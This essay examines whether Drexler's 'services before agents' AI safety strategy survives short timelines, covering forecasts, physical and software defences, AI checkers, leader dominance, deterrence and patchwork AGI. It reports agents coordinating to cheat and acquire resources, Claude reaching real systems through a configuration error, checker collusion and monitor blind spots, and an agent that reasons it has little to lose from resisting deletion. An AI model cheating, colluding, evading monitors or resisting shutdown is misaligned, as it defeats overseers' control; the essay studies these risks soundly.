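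A vaccine for one pathogen also comes after the pathogen, whereas Drexler wants defences in place before an attack. Some physical protection works against almost anything that spreads through the air, such as good masks, air filters and ultraviolet lamps that kill germs. Engineers already know how to make these, so nearly all the remaining time is deployment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has five million large buildings and its workers can fit filters and lamps in 10,000 of them a day, so the job takes 500 days. A better lamp shortens the job only if workers can make or install it faster. But if they start 500 days before superintelligent services arrive, they can finish before the gap begins.

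Deployment was also the slow part for open-source software, but much of that delay comes from a shortage of human attention. AI could take over more of the checking and patching once maintainers trust it enough. Preparation time for software could then fall from years to weeks, while physical defences could still take more than a year.

### Whether the protective services come first

Defenders can't deploy a protection until they have a service that can design it. In the LessWrong discussion of Drexler's report, Wei Dai argued that the order in which services arrive is a major problem for predicting whether a world of services would be safe, because services that increase the danger might come before those that reduce it. Dai thought people too readily treated services as interchangeable, or assumed that the helpful ones would be there when needed. Predicting the order would require working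 out how each service depends on the others and on new algorithms, ideas and computing power. Dai thought this was so hard to do in advance that any forecast would stay very uncertain until late in the process.

In cybersecurity, the dangerous skill came before the protection. Anthropic announced a model that was exceptionally good at exploiting flaws in April 2026, and announced the proofs for 123 libraries 198 days later. The harm was limited at first because Anthropic controlled access to the model and let defenders use it before the public could. A company can therefore partly compensate when the dangerous skill arrives first, as long as nobody else releases the same ability.

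This is harder with pathogens. A service that can design a vaccine may need much the same knowledge of biology as one that can design a virus, so the two could arrive together. The attacker might then need only one laboratory, while the defenders would need trials, factories and clinics in every country. Even a vaccine that worked against many pathogens would take time to reach people. If it were tested, made and distributed as quickly as the COVID-19 vaccines, the service that designed it would have to arrive almost two years before the one that could design a virus to protect half of the world's people in time.

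## Which conclusions survive a short gap

Some forecasters now expect less than two years between the automation of AI research and AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything. If they are right, Drexler's conclusions have to hold with a gap of a few months, or with no gap.

### How short the gap may be

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecast dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They put the chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. In August, even the group member who expected the fastest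 progress gave the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Both milestones describe what AI can do, so neither marks the arrival of an AGI agent. They are more useful for estimating when the gap might start. If the first comes in July 2027 and the second by the end of that year, people would have at most six months between automated research and something close to comprehensive services. Any further time would depend mostly on everyone with access holding back from building an AGI agent.

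The new dates are based largely on METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. METR's figures give nearly the same result. It found that progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase, which implies a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 from AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%.

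The group then estimated the date of the superhuman researcher in several ways:

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit of each extra point on a benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
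| Extend workers' own estimates of how much AI adds to their output | mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

Several of these estimates use data from the same company, so they support each other less than they seem to. The METR measurement behind them is also uncertain. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the forecasts, Anthropic's combined test score used to rise by about 15 points a year and now rises by about 29. But when METR changed its assumptions about how hard the tests were, the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. At 1.1 times, AI would have accelerated very little, and the forecasters would lose their main reason for moving the dates.

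The February date looks the least secure. In the runs that produce it, AI in September 2026 typically already had the research judgement of a median human researcher. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding in November that none of the evaluations designed by AI models was useful.

What happens after research is automated depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Researchers at Forethought describe this with a number *r*, which is how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort behind it doubles once. One more doubling of the software then requires the accumulated research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), while software that is twice as good does research twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

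2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates. The table shows how long ten doublings, about a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took three months:

| *r* | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 74 months |
| 1 | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 19 months |
| 2 | 10 months |

The calculation leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and limits to how efficient software can become. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Forethought's Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden include such a limit. They estimate about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into that time.

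Other people have changed their forecasts too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Christiano's forecast is about when the gap ends, so if he is right, defenders may have less than a year left, no matter which service they count as its start.

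### When institutions set the pace

The strongest disagreement is about how much the speed of AI research matters outside the laboratory. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast society changes. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Their view builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet.

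They also doubt that today's measurements tell us much about automated research. Most tests used to track it have answers that are easy to check, and Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on such tests and on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. The AI Futures Project's forecast fails if this difference persists, because a superhuman researcher has to choose good problems as well as solve them. If agents' judgement improves along with their other abilities, the rejections may reflect only the limits of agents in 2026.

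Even if Kapoor and colleagues are right about institutions, that alone doesn't make Drexler's strategy safer, because slow institutions delay defences too. A hospital that takes a year to approve a diagnostic system may also take a year to approve new air filters. A company that builds an agent for its own use may not need anyone's permission, so the same institutions might not delay the agent at all.

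Institutions delay some of the harm an agent could cause. An agent that needs laboratory equipment, for example, has to get past suppliers who check their customers, and slow, suspicious suppliers help defenders. Institutions therefore give defenders more time only where they delay attacks more than they delay protection.

Kapoor and colleagues want to find out which institutional delays people can remove, for example by rethinking how regulators test drugs, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work even when attackers have good AI. Most of these reforms could begin before SI-level services exist, which would leave less preparation to fit into the gap.

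### Recursive improvement without an agent

Drexler's claim that AI research can speed up without a self-improving agent would remain true even if an agent arrived on the same day as the services. The record at Anthropic supports the claim so far.

The main safety benefit is that people can stop between one model and the next, but this benefit shrinks as new models arrive faster. METR spent eleven weeks studying research at Anthropic. If a new generation of models arrived every three weeks, almost four would appear during a study of that length, and its conclusions would be about models the company had already replaced. People can prevent this by checking each model before starting on the next, but they would have to accept slower progress than their competitors.

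### AI systems that check other AI systems

Drexler's plan to have AI systems check each other without colluding doesn't require agents to arrive late, because checkers can examine the work of both agents and services. But the plan only works if people have good reason to trust the checkers.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how far one leading developer had got in establishing such trust. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour their developers didn't intend. It claimed that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. But if such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. It also had Claude review the assessment.

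Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on the company's internal report, so a deeper investigation might have reassured them or worried them more.

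This weakens the case for having superintelligent services check each other. People can safely use a checker that is too weak to do much harm. That reason for trust doesn't apply to a superintelligent checker, and METR found the other reasons much less convincing. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it's hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them.

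AI checking can still be very useful. When Anthropic looked for cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' computers, it first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, and they found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic discovered this set, which contained a fourth incident, while assembling material for METR.

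Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed. Software scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the software flagged. The search found all four known incidents and no others as serious. No human team could have read that many transcripts. But Claude saw only the flagged 2%, so it would have missed any incident that left no such signs. Claude also belongs to the same model family as the systems it reviewed.

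Adding more checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three checkers misses 10% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 0.1%. If they share a blind spot that covers 5% of dangerous actions and their other mistakes are independent, all three miss just over 5%, and adding more checkers with the same blind spot can't reduce that below 5%.

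Collusion is also harder to dismiss than it was in 2019. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a review of the year since the book of the same name, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount how groups of OpenAI's agents coordinated that summer to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. Nobody had set these agents up as each other's critics, with separate instructions and no shared memory, so the episode doesn't refute Drexler's design. It does mean developers have to build that separation deliberately and keep testing it.

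This testing takes time, but people can do it with models that aren't yet dangerous. They can also use an older, better-understood model to monitor a newer one, though it will miss some things the newer model can do.

### Keeping any one agent from dominating

Drexler argues that an agent won't have the superpowers Bostrom describes if the systems around it are together at least as capable. This conclusion depends on relative capability, so a short gap doesn't refute it, though a developer with a fast-growing lead might.

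In section 34 of his 2019 report, Drexler warns that if progress accelerates steeply and depends on tools a company keeps to itself, one company may get far ahead of its competitors and hold most of the strong capabilities. The balance of power he describes therefore becomes less secure as the recursive improvement he predicts gets faster.

For example, suppose that a leader is six months ahead of three equally capable rivals. If capability doubles every *D* months, the leader is 2^(6/*D*) times as capable as each rival:

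| Doubling time | Leader compared with one rival | Leader compared with all three combined |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 0.5 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 0.7 times |
| 3 months | 4 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 21 times |

The leader is six months ahead in every row, but it surpasses its rivals' combined capabilities only in the last two. Real capabilities don't add up this simply, since three mediocre strategists may not equal one good one. This makes the leader's position stronger than it appears in the table.

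The leader could reduce the danger by running other copies of its best model against an agent that escapes its control, so the defenders needn't come from a rival company. But if the copies share the agent's flaws, they may fail to notice the agent or even help it. Theft could also reduce the danger by narrowing the lead. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman researcher, and perhaps the model itself. But the theft would also give more people the means to build an agent.

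Developers have reasons to protect their leads. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the company can do much more to raise the industry's safety standards if it stays at the frontier. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted parts of the review of its research to remove information that could help other developers speed up. The redactions may be sensible, but they make it harder for outsiders to judge how large the company's lead has become.

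As a remedy, Drexler suggests in section 34 dividing complementary capabilities among organisations so that they depend on each other and can see what the others are doing. For instance, one might train the models while another controls the data centres. They would have to agree to this before one of them gained a large lead, since a company already 21 times as capable as its rivals has little reason to share control.

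### Defences finished in advance

The conclusion that people can complete strong defences before the first hostile agent arrives depends on the gap. In the invented example, where preparation takes 30 months, a six-month gap is long enough only if AI makes the whole job five times faster without making the agent arrive sooner.

Software defences could improve that much. Physical defences probably can't, because much of the work is likely to be trials, manufacturing and delivery, as it was in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign. Yudkowsky and colleagues report that AI agents were hacking companies by July 2026, only three months after Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to its best hacking model. The agents were far from superintelligent and did no lasting damage to civilisation, but the volunteers who maintain open-source software had barely started on their backlog.

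If the short forecasts are right, people should not expect to use SI-level services to finish a worldwide system of physical security. But they can start building it before the services arrive, using technology that engineers already understand.

### Substitutes for time

Greater resources can replace time when people can divide the work. Suppose a defence needs 60 days of testing that nobody can speed up, followed by 440 days of installation by one team. With *m* teams, it takes

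60 + 440/*m*

days. Ten teams finish in 104 days instead of 500, but even a million teams need the first 60. Drexler's point that a civilisation could devote enormous resources to its defence is therefore most useful for installation, and only if somebody has already trained the teams and stocked the equipment.

Deterrence might make people wait even when the defences are unfinished. Drexler has argued in a talk that anyone who wants to take over the world must also overthrow the government of China, which would respond to a credible attempt. If success is worth *V* to the aggressor and failure costs *L*, an attempt with probability *p* of success is worth making only when

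*p* > *L* / (*V* + *L*).

If failure would be nine times as bad for an attacker as success would be good, an attempt is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 90%. Threats of punishment make failure worse, so they can delay somebody from building an agent for conquest.

One critic of the talk objected that a secret advance in hardware could give a single country far better AI than everyone else and make it much less afraid of retaliation. SI-level services might advise their owner that whoever acts first is certain to win. In that case *p* is 1, and no finite punishment is large enough to deter it. States would also have to agree on what counts as aggression, since the same data centre can be used to design vaccines or plan a war.

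These objections seem strongest when progress is fastest, because leads are large then and governments have little time to notice them. Deterrence also works poorly on the agent itself. If a company is going to delete an agent next month anyway, the agent has little to lose from a failed attempt, at least if its goals require it to keep running. Its builders are easier to deter, provided people know who they are.

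Bounded agents could serve as defenders. Unlike a service that waits for a client's request, they could watch a network all night, isolate an infected computer within a second and hand over to an engineer. This makes good use of agents that arrive early, so it needs no gap. But limiting a defender's job doesn't guarantee that it will stay within those limits. In all four incidents that Anthropic found, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to real systems. A defensive agent with permission to counterattack could make the same mistake on a larger scale.

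The defender's timing also matters. Anthropic's *Risk Report* separates monitoring that examines activity afterwards from measures that block it, such as restricted test environments. Reviewing a transcript the next morning is good enough if the agent has written bad code, but no use if it has already released a copy of itself that nobody can recall.

Drexler's strategic writing has moved towards these substitutes. In his 2023 review of the report, he skipped sections 26 to 37, including section 32, where he had argued for unopposed preparation. Skipping it doesn't mean he had abandoned the argument. But his plan since 2024, which includes verified agreements and mass-produced defences, suits a short gap better than his 2019 plan, because much of the slow work, though not the manufacturing, can happen before the gap begins.

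### General ability without a single agent

The argument so far has assumed that somebody builds the AGI agent. In Google DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin, Jacobs and colleagues consider another possibility, which they call patchwork AGI, where general ability first appears in a group of AI agents that have complementary skills but individually fall well short of it. For example, to analyse a company, one agent might find its accounts, another extract the figures, a third write the code to compare them and a fourth coordinate the work.

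This resembles Drexler's collection of services, but Tomašev and colleagues emphasise its dangers. If the group as a whole began to behave like an agent, the gap could end without anyone deciding to end it. An inspector who checked each company's models separately might find nothing wrong.

They propose that agents deal with each other inside controlled markets, which developers could seal off fully or partly from the outside economy. Market rules would govern the transactions, the agents would have reputations to lose, and auditors could trace what had happened. In the example, an auditor might notice that the agent hired to find accounts had started buying computing power for the other three, although none of their owners had asked for it.

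These safeguards don't depend on a gap between services and agents, since they apply to both, but they must cover most of the agents that matter. An owner who can earn more by letting an agent trade outside the market has a reason to do so, just as a company that dislikes financial regulation may move its business abroad. A patchwork also helps defenders because many owners can each switch off a part of it, as long as the remaining parts can't quickly find a replacement.

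### Where researchers should put their effort

Richard Ngo argued in *Comments on CAIS* that even if services come first, safety researchers should still focus on agents with unbounded goals, though he was less confident of this than of his other claims. He expects that people will eventually be able to build such agents. The agents would then overtake collections of services, because they would have a more efficient internal structure and put more effort into improving themselves.

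He also thinks agents are much more likely to cause an existential catastrophe, and that there is usually more room to reduce the risk of a likely disaster. For example, cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths removes only four and a half. Researchers should therefore prefer to work on services only if that work is much easier.

The reply to Ngo was that if AGI agents arrive long enough after services, people could use the services to build worldwide systems for controlling new AGIs. Research on services would then reduce the risk from agents as well. Under the AI Futures Project's forecasts, there may not be enough time to build those systems, so the reply is much weaker.

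Some of the case for research on services survives a short gap, because Ngo's comparison assumes that research on services and research on agents don't overlap. In his example, work on services comes out half a percentage point behind. It would catch up if it also cut the risk from agents from 50% to 49.5%. Research on AI checkers could easily do that, since the same models now run both bounded services and long-running agents. Research that helps only with services, such as a better way to specify the limits of a translation job, wouldn't reduce the risk from agents, and Ngo is probably right that it shouldn't come first if the gap is short.
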